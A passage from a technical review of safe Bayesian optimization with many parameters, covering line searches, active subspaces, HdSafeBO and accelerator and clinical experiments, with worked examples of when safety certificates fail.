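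Clipping also breaks the argument, because the machine runs the clipped setting while k_A describes the unclipped one. As a function of y, the clipped g generally has a kink wherever a parameter reaches its limit, but the squared-exponential space contains only smooth functions. Linear constraints like ALEBO's avoid the problem. REMBO's kernel on the clipped settings also avoids it, because the restriction proof works for any fixed map from y to a setting, as long as the kernel compares the settings the machine runs. The warped kernel of Binois and colleagues does not compare those settings, so the proof does not cover it.

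A kernel defined on the full space also lets the engineer keep all earlier trials when switching to another random slice through the seed, but β must then be computed from the information gain of the full space. REMBO's separate embeddings cannot share data when each has its own model over y.

### How far a certificate reaches

The restricted kernel keeps the search safe but does not make each trial more informative. A noiseless measurement of g = 1 still certifies points only within 0.47 lengthscales, as in the full space. Little of that distance lies along the directions that matter, because a random d-dimensional slice contains, on average, only a fraction d/D of the squared length of any given direction. With D = 100 parameters and d = 4, moving one lengthscale in an important direction takes about five lengthscales along the slice. One certificate therefore moves the important coordinate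 by roughly 0.09 lengthscales, compared with 0.47 for an engineer who knew the direction.

Only a kernel that ignores the unimportant directions would remove this handicap, and building one requires knowing Φ. With such a kernel, the certificate would depend on the low-dimensional assumption after all.

This may be one reason no published method appears to run SafeOpt in a random embedding of several dimensions. Kirschner and colleagues run it on one-dimensional slices. SafeOpt-HD, from *Opening the Black Box*, uses a possibly inaccurate simulator to shrink the search domain and does not use a random embedding.

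HdSafeBO, by Wei and colleagues, comes closest. They prove that a safety guarantee carries over from a low-dimensional space to the full one if the mapping between them preserves distances, which a linear map does exactly when its columns are perpendicular unit vectors. They choose their linear mapping by principal component analysis, not at random. This analysis finds the directions along which the initial data vary most, and may miss directions in which g changes. In a test with 1,000 parameters and an effective dimension of 40, they used 50 components, and HdSafeBO had a larger share of safe trials than any competitor.

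HdSafeBO also gives up the certified safe set. It admits a point if the upper confidence bound on g, rather than the lower one, is at least 0. According to Wei and colleagues' analysis, this rule is compatible only with a required safety probability below 50 percent for each trial. For a stricter requirement, the algorithm has to use the lower bound, which brings back the slow expansion that the upper bound was meant to avoid.

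## Can a search along single lines stay safe without knowing the structure?

Certificates remain valid on a random slice with several dimensions, but the slice soon becomes too large for SafeOpt. A single line is always small enough, so Kirschner and colleagues search along one line, move to the best setting on it, and draw another line through that setting. They call this method LineBO, or SafeLineBO when it uses SafeOpt to search each line. The engineer doesn't need to know which parameters interact or how many directions matter.

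### One line at a time

The search starts at the safe seed. Each round of SafeLineBO has four steps:

1. Choose a direction l, a vector of length 1.
2. Consider the settings x̂ + αl, where x̂ is the best setting so far and α is any number that keeps every parameter within its limits.
3. Run SafeOpt on this line until the confidence intervals pin down the best reachable value to within a chosen error a.
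4. Make the best setting on the line the new x̂.

A few hundred grid points cover a line finely, and certifying the line takes few trials. For example, suppose g equals 1 along a line five lengthscales long, the measurements have no noise, and β = 2. Each trial at the edge of the certified interval then extends the interval by at least 0.47 lengthscales, so fewer than a dozen trials certify the whole line.

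One Gaussian process over all D parameters keeps the data from every line, so earlier trials can tighten the bounds on a new line. The certificates hold for any g with norm at most B, whatever its structure, by the restriction result of the previous section. But β must account for the information in all the trials, not just those on the current line. That information is at most the sum of the information gains on the separate lines. For K lines and a squared-exponential kernel, this sum is at most of order K(log T)², without D in the exponent.

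Kirschner and colleagues also allow a separate model for each line, which saves computing time but discards the results from earlier lines. Each line then needs its own share of δ, which raises β only slightly.

### Random, coordinate and uphill directions

Most of the theory concerns random directions. On average, the squared slope of f along a random direction is 1/D of the squared slope along the steepest direction. With D = 40 parameters, a typical random line is therefore about 16 percent as steep as the steepest line.

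A search along coordinate directions changes one parameter at a time. Kirschner and colleagues found these directions efficient on many benchmarks, perhaps because the test functions have symmetries. Coordinate directions also suit a seed in a corner of the parameter box. If ten gains all start at their minimum, only one random line in 512 contains any other allowed setting, but every coordinate line does.

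A third variant, DescentLineBO, estimates the uphill direction. (It is called "descent" because the original paper minimizes f.) It draws a random function from the posterior, takes a short step from x̂ along that function's gradient, runs a trial there and updates the model. After about 2D trials, it uses the gradient of the predicted mean as the direction of the next line. With 40 parameters, each direction takes about 80 trials, so a budget of 600 allows at most seven lines.

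The published pseudocode doesn't check these short steps against the certified safe set. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) fixes this with A-LineBO, which searches a small ball around x̂ and runs only certified settings there. It then draws the next line from the old best setting through the new one.

### How many lines it takes

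Leave safety aside for a moment. The global convergence proof rests on the chance that a random line passes close to the best setting. Near its maximum f*, a smooth function falls off at most quadratically, so every setting within a distance proportional to √τ of the maximum has a value within τ of f*. Only distance along the d_e important directions counts, where d_e is the effective dimension of f. A random line hits a ball of radius r in d_e dimensions with probability proportional to r^(d_e − 1), which here means τ^((d_e − 1)/2). If p is that probability, all K lines miss with probability at most e^(−pK). Setting this equal to δ and solving for τ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

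f* − f(x̂_K) ≤ C · ((1/K) · ln(1/δ))^(2/(d_e − 1)) + a,

where C depends on f and the parameter ranges.

The exponent contains d_e but not D. Unlike REMBO, the search adapts to d_e without needing its value as an input. The bound is still weak when many directions matter. Halving the gap takes twice as many lines if d_e = 3, 32 times as many if d_e = 11, and about 740,000 times as many if d_e = 40. Kirschner and colleagues describe the result as a property of random exploration.

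Low effective dimension speeds up the search, but the certificates don't need it.

Progress is faster close to a maximum. Suppose f curves downward in every direction, with a curvature between m and M. After K random lines, the expected gap is at most

(1 − m/(MD))^K · (initial gap) + aMD/m.

If M is ten times m and the error a is negligible, halving the gap takes at most 69 lines with 10 parameters and 277 with 40. The number of lines grows in proportion to the number of parameters D, not exponentially. The bound in terms of the number of trials T, for a squared-exponential kernel, is of order D^(3/2) · √(log T / T), which is polynomial in D.

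A function with unimportant directions is flat along them, so it doesn't meet the curvature condition as stated, but the argument still works within the important subspace. Projecting a random line onto that subspace gives a random line there, so d_e replaces D in the shrinking factor, as long as the parameter limits don't cut the line short. Coordinate lines lack this advantage. For example, if only 6 of 100 parameters matter, the function is constant along 94 of the 100 coordinate directions.

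Both rates assume that the search can use the whole line, but SafeOpt can use only the part it certifies as safe. In simulations with a threshold on f, the line methods still found clearly better settings than SafeOpt did on problems with two parameters, and than its swarm version did on problems with six and ten.

### A U-shaped safe set

A line search can reach the best safe setting in one round only if the whole straight segment from x̂ to that setting is safe. This always holds if the safe set is convex. Kirschner and colleagues mention a U-shaped safe set as a case that SafeOpt solves and LineBO does not.

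To see why, let two parameters run from 0 to 3, and let

g(x) = max(1 − x₂, |x₁ − 1.5| − 0.5) and f(x) = x₂ + x₁/10.

The unsafe settings form a block with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ above 1. The safe set is a left arm and a right arm joined by a strip along the bottom. The best safe setting is (3, 3), at the top of the right arm, where f = 3.3.

Suppose the search starts at (0.5, 2), where f = 2.05. A vertical line leads to (0.5, 3), and a horizontal one then leads to about (1, 3), where f = 3.1. The search can't get any further, because it only moves to settings where f is at least 2.05, and all of these have x₂ ≥ 1.75. A straight segment between two such settings stays at or above x₂ = 1.75, so it can't pass underneath the block.

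Three safe coordinate moves would be enough: down to x₂ = 0.5, across to x₁ = 3, and up to x₂ = 3. But f would drop from 3.1 to 0.6 on the first move, and LineBO doesn't accept a worse setting. SafeOpt on the full square can get around the block because it also runs trials to expand the certified set, even where f is low. Kirschner and colleagues doubt that this limitation is severe in practice, especially if the optimum is far from any unsafe setting.

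### Sticking at a straight boundary

A search along coordinate lines can get stuck even when the safe set is convex. Let g(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂ and f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, with both parameters between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), f is 1.5 and g is 0. Raising either parameter makes g negative, which is unsafe, and lowering either one reduces f, so no safe move along a coordinate line improves on this setting. The best safe setting is (1, 0), where f = 2, and the straight path to it runs diagonally along the boundary.

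A search stuck at the safety boundary can escape along a random line, but not easily. Let θ be the angle between the uphill direction of f and the direction straight out of the safe set. If the boundary is flat, a random line contains a safe improvement with probability θ/π, whatever the number of parameters. In the example θ is 18 degrees, so about one line in ten helps. If the boundary is curved, θ usually shrinks to zero as the search approaches the best safe setting, so useful lines become rarer.

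Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify this weakness and point out that LineBO has a safety proof but no convergence proof under constraints. Their own method, LB-SGD, climbs the function

f(x) + η · Σᵢ log gᵢ(x),

whose second term falls toward minus infinity as any gᵢ approaches 0. It estimates the gradient from trials near the current setting and takes smaller steps near the boundary. Instead of a kernel and a norm bound, it needs a limit on how fast the gradients of f and the safety functions can change.

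An experiment compared LB-SGD with random-direction SafeLineBO on a single smooth peak in 2, 10 and 20 dimensions, with ten runs each. When an ellipsoidal constraint put the best safe setting on the boundary, the line search tended to get stuck at worse boundary points. It was also slow to compute, taking 1,038 seconds in 20 dimensions, compared with 2.7 seconds for LB-SGD with the same number of trials. When a wider ellipsoid left the peak inside the safe set, the line search no longer tended to get stuck and could be very efficient.

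This is good evidence against random lines when the optimum is on the boundary, which is common in safe tuning. It is weaker evidence against the uphill variant, which the comparison left out. But LB-SGD finds only a local optimum, and for general smooth functions its worst-case number of trials grows as D²/ε⁷, where ε is the target accuracy. Halving ε multiplies that number by 128.

### The free-electron laser

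A trial on the Swiss Free Electron Laser takes about a second and a half, so a method that needs hundreds of trials is practical there. In the 2019 experiments, machine experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters, including magnet currents and beam positions. Kirschner and colleagues detuned the machine by hand, then ran two methods twice each from the same starting point: the uphill variant and Nelder–Mead, a classical search method that accelerator operators often use as a benchmark. The uphill variant improved the pulse energy faster and reached a higher final value. After 600 trials, or about 15 minutes, the line search had surpassed the previous expert setting. There was one successful run with 40 parameters.

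The safety evidence is limited. The constraint was a minimum pulse energy, so f and g came from the same measurement. SafeLineBO kept the energy above this minimum, which matters to scientists using the beam during tuning. The experiment couldn't use the electron-loss monitors because of technical problems, so it didn't test whether the method can prevent the losses that damage the machine.

### Proton beams and interlocks

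The 2022 study provides a harder test, on the High Intensity Proton Accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, whose beam has an average power of 1.3 megawatts. The aim was to reduce beam losses while keeping 224 signals, mostly currents, temperatures and loss readings, within their limits. If a signal goes too far, an interlock shuts off the beam.

Kirschner and colleagues compared line searches along uphill and coordinate directions. In the localized variants, each trial on a line can be at most 10 percent of the parameter range away from the current best setting. Large steps are a problem on this machine because its feedback systems need time to settle. In the low-intensity test, a search with unrestricted steps took about 1.5 times as long as the localized uphill search.

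| Beam and parameters | Method | Safety constraints in the search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intensity, 5 | Safe line searches | Yes | No interlocks |
| Low intensity, 5 | Uphill line search | No | Interlock at trial 19 |
| Low intensity, 5 | Nelder–Mead | No | Violations at trials 2–4, interlock at trial 12 |
| Low intensity, 5 | CMA-ES | No | Violation at trial 12, no interlock |
| Full intensity, 16 | Localized uphill line search | Yes | No interlocks in two runs |
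| Full intensity, 16 | Localized coordinate line search | Yes | Interlock, stopped after 110 trials |
| Full intensity, 16 | CMA-ES | No | Interlock, stopped after 50 trials |

In the low-intensity test, a line search without safety constraints shut off the beam, while the same kind of search with them ran to the end. At full intensity, a safe search also shut off the beam. That experiment used an earlier configuration, which merged the 224 signals into one constraint by taking the worst of them at each setting. The worst of many smooth signals has kinks wherever one overtakes another, so it lies outside the function space of a smooth kernel. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either this mismatch or a noisy reading close to its limit caused the shutoff.

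The search also had little protection against such errors. The full-intensity runs had no safety margin, while the low-intensity runs kept predictions at least 10 percent below each limit. The confidence width β was 1 throughout, so if the lower bound at a setting is exactly 0, g has a 16 percent chance of being negative there under the model. With so few runs, the two successes of the uphill variant don't show that uphill directions are safer than coordinate ones.

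After an unexpectedly unsafe evaluation, the search can be left with no setting within its step limit that it can certify as safe. Kirschner and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier safe setting and shortening the lengthscale. They also plot the model along each line during the run so that operators can spot a poor fit and adjust the model. Changing the kernel during the run is sensible in practice, but the confidence theorem requires a fixed kernel.

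They also returned to the free-electron laser, this time with 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint. They observed no losses during tuning, so the experiment barely tested the constraint.

### Slower machines and larger problems

On the electric motor described earlier, 600 trials would take more than 40 hours, and within 100 trials the line searches fell well behind the additive optimizer.

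Line searches have also done poorly with very many parameters. In the 1,000-parameter test by Wei and colleagues, LineBO reached an average score of 3.07 after 500 trials, compared with 3.96 for their own HdSafeBO. LineBO's share of safe trials was 78 percent, the same as for CMA-ES, which offers no safety guarantee. The method is listed as LineBO, not SafeLineBO, so it may have been run without SafeOpt's certificates. In a simulated task where 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it, LineBO never achieved a positive reward, even after principal component analysis had cut the number of parameters from 3,575 to 325.

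Ngo, Ha and colleagues (2024) go further in *BOIDS*, judging LineBO uncompetitive with recent methods despite its strong theory. They suspect this is because its directions are random and a single line offers too few candidates. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because their tests used the coordinate version of LineBO. The tests covered six problems with 100 to 500 parameters and no safety constraints. Their method, BOIDS, points its lines toward the best settings found so far, and it outperformed LineBO and the other competitors on most of the problems. When they replaced these lines with random ones on two of the problems, BOIDS performed much worse.

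A safe line search could use these directions, since a safety certificate doesn't depend on how the line was chosen. Adopting all of BOIDS would be harder, because it uses the line only as a starting point and then looks for the next trial in the surrounding space, where SafeOpt's grid would again be too large to search.

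## Can the important directions be learned without unsafe trials?

A random line runs mostly along directions that hardly matter. If the engineer knew the few important directions, the search could move along those alone, and a kernel that depended only on them would extend each certificate much farther. Several methods try to learn these directions from data. This is reasonable for the objective f, but the informative data for the safety function g may lie in the unsafe region.

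### Averaging the gradient

The usual definition of an important direction starts from the gradient ∇g, the list of slopes of g along each parameter. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a D × D matrix, and averaging that matrix over settings x drawn from a density ρ gives

C = E[∇g(x) ∇g(x)ᵀ].

Let w₁, …, w_D be the eigenvectors of C, sorted so that the eigenvalues fall from λ₁ to λ_D. As Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, show,

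λᵢ = E[(wᵢᵀ∇g(x))²].

Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of g along its eigenvector. The first d eigenvectors span the active subspace. For example, exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) depends on both parameters but changes only along the direction (0.7, 0.3), so λ₂ is zero. The gradient at any single point gives this direction.

When the discarded eigenvalues are small but not zero, the best approximation that uses only the kept directions is the average of g over the discarded ones. Call it G. Its error satisfies

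E[(g − G)²] ≤ C₁(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D).

The proof fixes the kept coordinates and bounds how much g varies over the rest. A Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function by a constant times its average squared gradient, and the average squared gradient over the discarded directions is the sum of their eigenvalues.

In *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2019) point out that C₁ can depend on which directions are discarded, and that it can be arbitrarily large for exponentially distributed parameters. Constantine and colleagues' statement that C₁ depends only on the domain and on ρ is therefore wrong in general. If the density is uniform on a convex region of diameter Δ, the constant (Δ/π)² works for every choice of directions. (The formula printed in the 2019 paper omits the square, but the units require it.) For ten parameters that each run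 from 0 to 1, this constant is about 1.

In practice the engineer estimates C from a sample of gradients. A simulator can sometimes compute a gradient directly, but a physical machine returns only values, so each gradient takes D + 1 trials. Errors in the estimated directions matter too. If the estimated eigenvectors are off by ε, the bound becomes

C₁(ε√(λ₁ + … + λ_d) + √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D))²,

and some of the large eigenvalues leak into the error. With C₁ = 1, kept eigenvalues that sum to 1 and discarded ones equal to zero, an ε of 0.1 allows a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

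### Recovering the subspace before optimizing

Djolonga, Krause and Cevher (2013) turn this idea into an optimizer in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Bandits*. Their algorithm, SI-BO, assumes that the effective dimension k of f, or an upper bound on it, is known. It works in three stages.

1. Draw a set of centers at random from the unit sphere in D dimensions. At each center, take short steps in many random directions and record how much f changes.
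2. Estimate the gradients at all the centers jointly. They all lie in the same k directions, so the matrix that contains them has rank at most k, and an algorithm for low-rank matrix recovery can exploit this. The k leading singular vectors of the result span the estimated subspace.
3. Spend the remaining trials on ordinary Bayesian optimization inside that subspace.

SI-BO gave the first regret bound for noisy Bayesian optimization that grows polynomially with D instead of exponentially, but the polynomial is steep. Without noise, learning the subspace takes on the order of k³D² trials, which is 80,000 for k = 2 and D = 100 if constants are ignored. With noise, the regret bound contains D⁷. SI-BO did far better in experiments than these bounds suggest. On functions with two important directions hidden among 100 parameters, it overtook both a search in a random subspace and a search in the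 full space within 3,500 trials, and it still worked reasonably when k was set to 1 or 3 instead of 2.

The last stage could include a safety constraint. Suppose g depends on exactly k directions and the machine runs only settings on the estimated slice. Djolonga and colleagues prove that misalignment multiplies the squared norm of the function by at most 1/(cos θ₁ · … · cos θ_k), where the θ's are the angles between the true and estimated subspaces. Two angles of 60 degrees would double the norm bound B. The confidence intervals remain valid with the larger B, but to set it the engineer has to know how large the angles could be.

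The first stage has no such protection. The centers lie on a sphere only slightly smaller than the ball-shaped search domain, so the algorithm runs trials all around the outer part of the domain before it has any model of what is safe.

### What trials near the seed can miss

The obvious fix is to measure gradients only inside the certified safe set. The error bound still holds, but ρ then covers only that set, so the bound limits the average error only inside the set.

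Take three parameters that each run from −1 to 1, a safe seed at the origin, and

g(x) = 1 − 0.1x₃ − 2x₁x₂.

If the trials stay within 0.05 of the seed in each parameter, the eigenvalue for x₃ is 0.01 and those for x₁ and x₂ are 0.0033 each, so a one-dimensional active subspace would consist of x₃ alone. Over the whole cube, the eigenvalue for x₃ is still 0.01, but those for x₁ and x₂ are 1.33 each. If the engineer keeps only x₃ and pools trials with the same x₃ value, the model predicts values between 0.9 and 1.1 everywhere and certifies the entire cube as safe, although about 8 percent of it is unsafe.

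Re-estimating the directions as the certified set grows helps only after the algorithm has entered a new region, because the decision to enter always relies on directions learned outside it. Each update also changes the kernel, but the confidence theorem requires a fixed kernel.

Early in a search, the number of trials sets an even simpler limit. N trials can inform a linear model about slopes in at most N − 1 directions, so with 100 parameters, 20 safe trials leave at least 81 directions in which nothing has varied. *SABLE* (2026), a Bayesian optimizer for designs with thousands of parameters, uses this fact but also searches outside the directions it has data on, with the length of that step set by an exploration schedule. Such a step makes sense for an objective, but the trials give no information about a safety function's slope in those directions.

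### A deep pit that the average hides

Suppose the engineer could somehow sample gradients over the whole domain without risk, for example in a perfect simulator. The active subspace can still leave out a danger, because it ranks directions by an average. Let ten parameters run from 0 to 1, and let

g(x) = 0.5 + x₁ − 2·exp(−r²/2w²),

where r is the distance of (x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Away from the pit, g is at least 0.5 or very nearly so. At the center of the pit it is between −1.5 and −0.5, whatever the value of x₁.

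The eigenvalue for x₁ is 1, because the slope along it is 1 everywhere. For each of the four pit coordinates, the eigenvalue is 2π²w². Narrowing the pit makes its walls steeper, so the squared slope grows as 1/w², but the volume where that slope occurs shrinks faster, as w⁴. A pit localized in m coordinates contributes in proportion to w^(m−2), so a narrow pit is harder to detect when more parameters interact.

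| Pit width w | Eigenvalue of each pit coordinate | Share of x₁ in the eigenvalue total | Root-mean-square error without the pit coordinates | Unsafe settings | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 56% | 0.062 | 1 in 790 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 84% | 0.016 | 1 in 12,700 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 97% | 0.0025 | 1 in 495,000 | 2.0 |

The model in the last row is wrong by 2 at the bottom of the pit and classifies that point as safe, yet it is an excellent approximation by the usual standards. Its typical error is 0.0025, and an engineer who keeps enough directions to cover 95 percent of the eigenvalue total would keep x₁ and drop the other nine. If f peaks at the bottom of the pit, the optimizer will go there to evaluate it.

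These are the exact eigenvalues, and a sample of gradients would usually show less of the pit's effect. Constantine and colleagues warn that gradient samples may not reveal the true directions if a function varies only in a small part of its domain. Here, 100 random gradients have a 22 percent chance of including one within three widths of the pit's center when w = 0.05, and a 0.6 percent chance when w = 0.02. SI-BO can also miss such directions, because its theory requires f to curve along every important direction at the center of the domain, and a narrow pit elsewhere produces almost no curvature there.

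A squared-exponential kernel on all ten parameters doesn't easily solve the problem either. Its function space contains a pit of width 0.05 only if the lengthscale is below about 0.07, and each certificate then covers only a very short distance, so the search would be safe but would hardly move.

### Shifting the model toward caution

If the reduced model is sometimes too optimistic, one can lower it everywhere by a fixed amount. *Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method* (Luneau, 2024) does this for engineering designs. (In the paper, a design is feasible when its constraint function is at most 0, so the shift is upward. Here g ≥ 0 is safe, so the shift is downward.) The engineer picks a probability τ, and the algorithm increases the shift until the model lies below the true g with an estimated probability of τ. One version estimates this probability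 by resampling the existing evaluations. Another uses a Chernoff bound, which tends to give a larger shift than necessary.

On a two-parameter test function with τ = 0.95, the resampling version was conservative at 95 percent of random points and the Chernoff version at 99 percent. Of the points that the shifted models classified as safe, at most 0.2 percent violated the true constraint.

A harder test had 512 design variables describing the distribution of two materials over a square. The goal was to use as little as possible of one material while keeping the thermal energy below a limit. Luneau reduced the energy constraint to a single direction, fitted a straight line to 50 samples, and used an optimizer to find the best design that the shifted model predicted would stay within the limit.

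| Chosen probability τ | Material used | Violation of the true limit |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.23 | 10.25% |
| 0.999 | 1.53 | 4.12% |
| 0.9999 | 1.63 | 2.62% |
| 0.99999 | 1.75 | 0.19% |
| 0.999999 | 1.87 | None |

With τ = 0.999, a random design should have at most one chance in a thousand of being worse than the model predicts. The optimizer still found such a design because it searches for the approved design that uses the least material, which pushes it toward places where the model's predictions are too optimistic. The final design stays within the limit but uses 17 percent more material than the 1.60 that an optimizer needed with the full constraint. A probability of one in a million is also far too small to establish with 50 samples, so τ here sets the level of caution rather than measuring the risk.

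A shift may help little, as the pit shows. With w = 0.02, lowering the one-direction model by 0.01 makes it conservative on 99.99 percent of the cube but leaves it almost 2 too high at the bottom of the pit. Removing that error requires a shift of about 2, which makes the model negative everywhere, so no point can be certified.

Luneau acknowledges that a function that varies a lot outside the active subspace may need a shift so large that no feasible design remains. The method also protects only the final design. Its evaluations run on a computer, where testing an infeasible design does no damage.

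### Directions from a model of the machine

The engineer can also look for directions before running any new controller. Fröhlich, Klenske and colleagues do this in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection* (2020). From recorded data on how a system responds to its inputs, they fit a linear model of its dynamics, estimate the uncertainty in that model, and draw many plausible models from the fit. For each one they compute the controller that would be optimal if the model were exact. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these controllers differ most, and Bayesian optimization searches mainly along those. One of their simulated tasks was a quadcopter controller with 48 parameters.

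The directions can be found without an unsafe trial, because the recorded data can come from a controller that already works. But the optimization itself has no safety constraint, and it enlarges the search region whenever the best predicted setting lies on its edge. The directions also describe uncertainty about which controller is best and have no particular connection to g, which may change fastest along a direction in which the sampled controllers do not differ.

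SafeOpt-HD adds the safety constraint. Aneri Muni developed it for a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, described in *Safe Policy Search in Higher Dimensions*. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, first searches a simulation that takes little compute for regions that combine good performance with safety. SafeOpt then runs only in those regions. Because these regions are sparse and irregular, another step generates more candidate settings inside them. *Opening the Black Box* reports that the method tuned a 48-parameter policy for full position control of a quadrotor while guaranteeing safety.

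This procedure can be safe even if the simulator is inaccurate. Choosing regions only restricts the search, so certificates remain valid if the kernel still compares all 48 parameters and its assumptions hold for the real quadrotor. A bad simulator then hurts performance, because the regions may contain no good controller, or the search may be unable to reach one from the seed through controllers certified as safe. If the engineer also took the kernel or the norm bound from the simulator, the simulator's errors would affect the certificates too.

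### HdSafeBO and the distances it needs

HdSafeBO, by Wei and colleagues, learns a low-dimensional space from data and runs its whole search there, models included. One iteration works as follows.

1. Map all past trials into the low-dimensional space, by PCA or by an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them.
2. Fit separate Gaussian processes to f and g in that space.
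3. Draw a box around the best safe setting found so far.
4. Keep the points in the box that pass the safety rule, and choose among them by Thompson sampling.
5. Map the chosen points back to full settings, run them, and double the box after a series of successes or halve it after a series of failures.

The safety guarantee also holds in the full space if the map back to it preserves distances. The usual kernels depend only on distance, so both spaces then give the same predictions and safety bounds.

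This is correct for settings on the slice, but step 1 maps in the other direction, from D dimensions to fewer. Any such linear map sends some nonzero vector v to zero. The settings x and x + v then land on the same point, however far apart they are, so the map can't preserve all distances. If one of the two settings is a safe past trial, the model treats the other as tested too. Wei and colleagues consider PCA suitable when the number of components exceeds the effective dimension, but that condition isn't sufficient. In the three-parameter example above, PCA would keep x₃ first if the initial trials varied x₃ widely and the other parameters only slightly.

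Wei and colleagues use an autoencoder with an extra training term that penalizes distorted distances. In the nerve-stimulation task described below, the correlation between distances before and after compression was 0.97, compared with 0.89 for a conventional autoencoder. Even with a high overall correlation, a few pairs can be badly distorted. They warn that an imperfect embedding could lead to unsafe behavior and advise checking its distances before the search begins.

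### How much safety the rule requires

The safety rule in step 4 admits a point if the upper confidence bound μ + βσ is at least 0. Under the model, a point that only just passes is safe with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Wei and colleagues set β = 2 in their experiments, so under the model each trial has at least a 2.3 percent chance of being safe.

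*High-dimensional Optimistic Safe Optimization with Projection to Distance-preserving, Quasi-physical Spaces* (Yi, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of the method, explains the choice. It addresses problems where most settings are safe and an occasional violation is tolerable. In such problems, an optimistic rule lets the search reach safe regions that no chain of settings certified as safe connects to the seed. These conditions are reasonable for some medical tuning, but they exclude machines that a single bad trial can destroy.

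Wei and colleagues also bound the expected total of all violations, each measured by how far g falls below 0. The bound includes a factor of 0.98 when β = 2, so the safety rule barely lowers it, and the worst single violation is hard to infer from a total.

### Tests in simulation and on a patient

In the 1,000-parameter test, 81 percent of HdSafeBO's trials were safe, against 77 to 78 percent for its five competitors. That left HdSafeBO with about 95 unsafe trials in each run of 500. Wei and colleagues drew g from a Gaussian process and set the threshold at −0.75. If that process had mean 0 and variance 1, the usual defaults, a random setting would be safe 77 percent of the time, so the competitors would have done no better than guessing and HdSafeBO only a little better. The standard error of HdSafeBO's share was 2 percentage points, so its lead in safety is uncertain. HdSafeBO's lead in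 the objective is much clearer.

In the bottle-turning task, the policy multiplies 65 observations by a matrix to control 55 simulated muscles. With PCA, the policy instead controls five patterns of combined muscle activation, which cuts its parameters from 3,575 to 325. A trial counted as safe if the bottle's landing speed stayed below 4.4, the average for random policies. HdSafeBO learned the task with a larger share of safe trials than the other methods, some of which only learned to drop the bottle gently.

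The five patterns came from simulator trials that weren't required to be safe. A reinforcement-learning agent practiced for 150,000 steps, and 1,000 further episodes supplied the muscle data for PCA. The bottle could fall in the simulator without doing harm, but the same practice would be dangerous on a real arm.

The safety rule probably wasn't the main source of the benefit either. When Wei and colleagues varied β from 0 to 16 on this task, the results stayed similar and safety got only slightly worse, even though a β of 16 excludes very little. Removing the rule altogether did cause more unsafe trials early on. Removing the local box made both performance and safety worse, so staying close to a setting known to work probably accounts for much of the benefit.

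The patient study comes closest to learning directions without any unsafe trial. Its aim was to activate one muscle group without the others, using an array of 16 electrodes implanted at a paraplegic patient's spinal cord. Wei and colleagues converted each stimulation pattern into an approximate map of its electric field with 52 × 14 pixels, then trained the autoencoder on synthetic maps to compress each map to 16 numbers. This training required no measurements on the patient. The autoencoder captures how the fields differ, but the method also assumes that patterns with similar fields have similar effects on the body, which is physically plausible but which the autoencoder's training cannot test. In simulated versions of the task, the learned space gave slightly better results than the random embeddings HeSBO and BAxUS, which ran without a safety constraint.

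After 132 initial trials with patterns in common clinical use, the study ran 504 more over a month, and HdSafeBO chose 441 of them. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight target muscles. The patient and therapists rated three of the algorithm's patterns unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none of the three caused pain or injury.

Only three of the 441 trials (0.7 percent) were unsafe. The rule guarantees only a 2.3 percent chance of safety per trial, so other precautions must explain most of the safety. The team allowed only patterns consistent with clinical experience, and therapists supervised every trial. In the earlier patient tests by Yi and colleagues, clinicians could also reject recommendations before patients received them. Without a comparison against random choices from the same restricted set, we can't tell how much the learned space or the model of g contributed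 to safety. Wei and colleagues expect more unsafe decisions if someone applies the method to a previously unexplored problem.

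## What does a certificate mean when the unsafe region lies outside the modeled subspace?

A model of g over a few coordinates can support two safety claims. Under restriction, every trial runs on one slice of the parameter space, and the certificate covers only settings on that slice. Unsafe settings elsewhere do no harm during the search, because the machine never runs them. Under pooling, trials count as the same point if they agree on the modeled coordinates, even if the others differ. The certificate then covers settings whose unmodeled coordinates have untested values.

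Take three parameters and the safety function

g(x) = 1 − x₃²,

which is negative when x₃ is above 1 or below −1. Suppose the engineer models g as a function of x₁ and x₂ only. While x₃ stays at 0, every trial is safe and measures 1, apart from noise. It is true that a setting (x₁, x₂) is safe with x₃ = 0. It is false that the setting is safe in general, because at x₃ = 1.2 it gives g = −0.44.

With a squared-exponential kernel, a full three-parameter model gives exactly the same predictions and standard deviations on the slice x₃ = 0 as a model without x₃, so you can't tell from the calculations which claim the engineer is relying on. The difference is what happens to x₃ on the machine. Measuring gradients on the slice wouldn't help either, because the slope of g along x₃ is zero everywhere there.

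### How pooling hides an unsafe trial

Suppose x₃ drifts between two trials at the same (x₁, x₂). The measurement is 1 in the first trial, at x₃ = 0, and −0.44 in the second, at x₃ = 1.2. The average is 0.28. With a prior variance of 1, an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2, the lower bound is 0.14, so the algorithm certifies the setting again.

An engineer would notice that noise of 0.1 can't explain two measurements 1.44 apart. Software that estimates the noise from the data would instead raise its estimate to about 0.72. The wider interval blocks the certificate at first, but after 28 trials, half at each value of x₃, the lower bound is above 0 again. The interval narrows around the average over x₃, which stays at 0.28 even though half the trials were unsafe.

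A lasting change after a run of safe trials takes even longer to detect. Suppose ten trials at x₃ = 0 measure 1, and then x₃ moves to 1.2 and stays there. The first unsafe trial lowers the pooled average only to 0.87. If the assumed noise stays at 0.1, the certificate remains in place until after the 21st unsafe trial.
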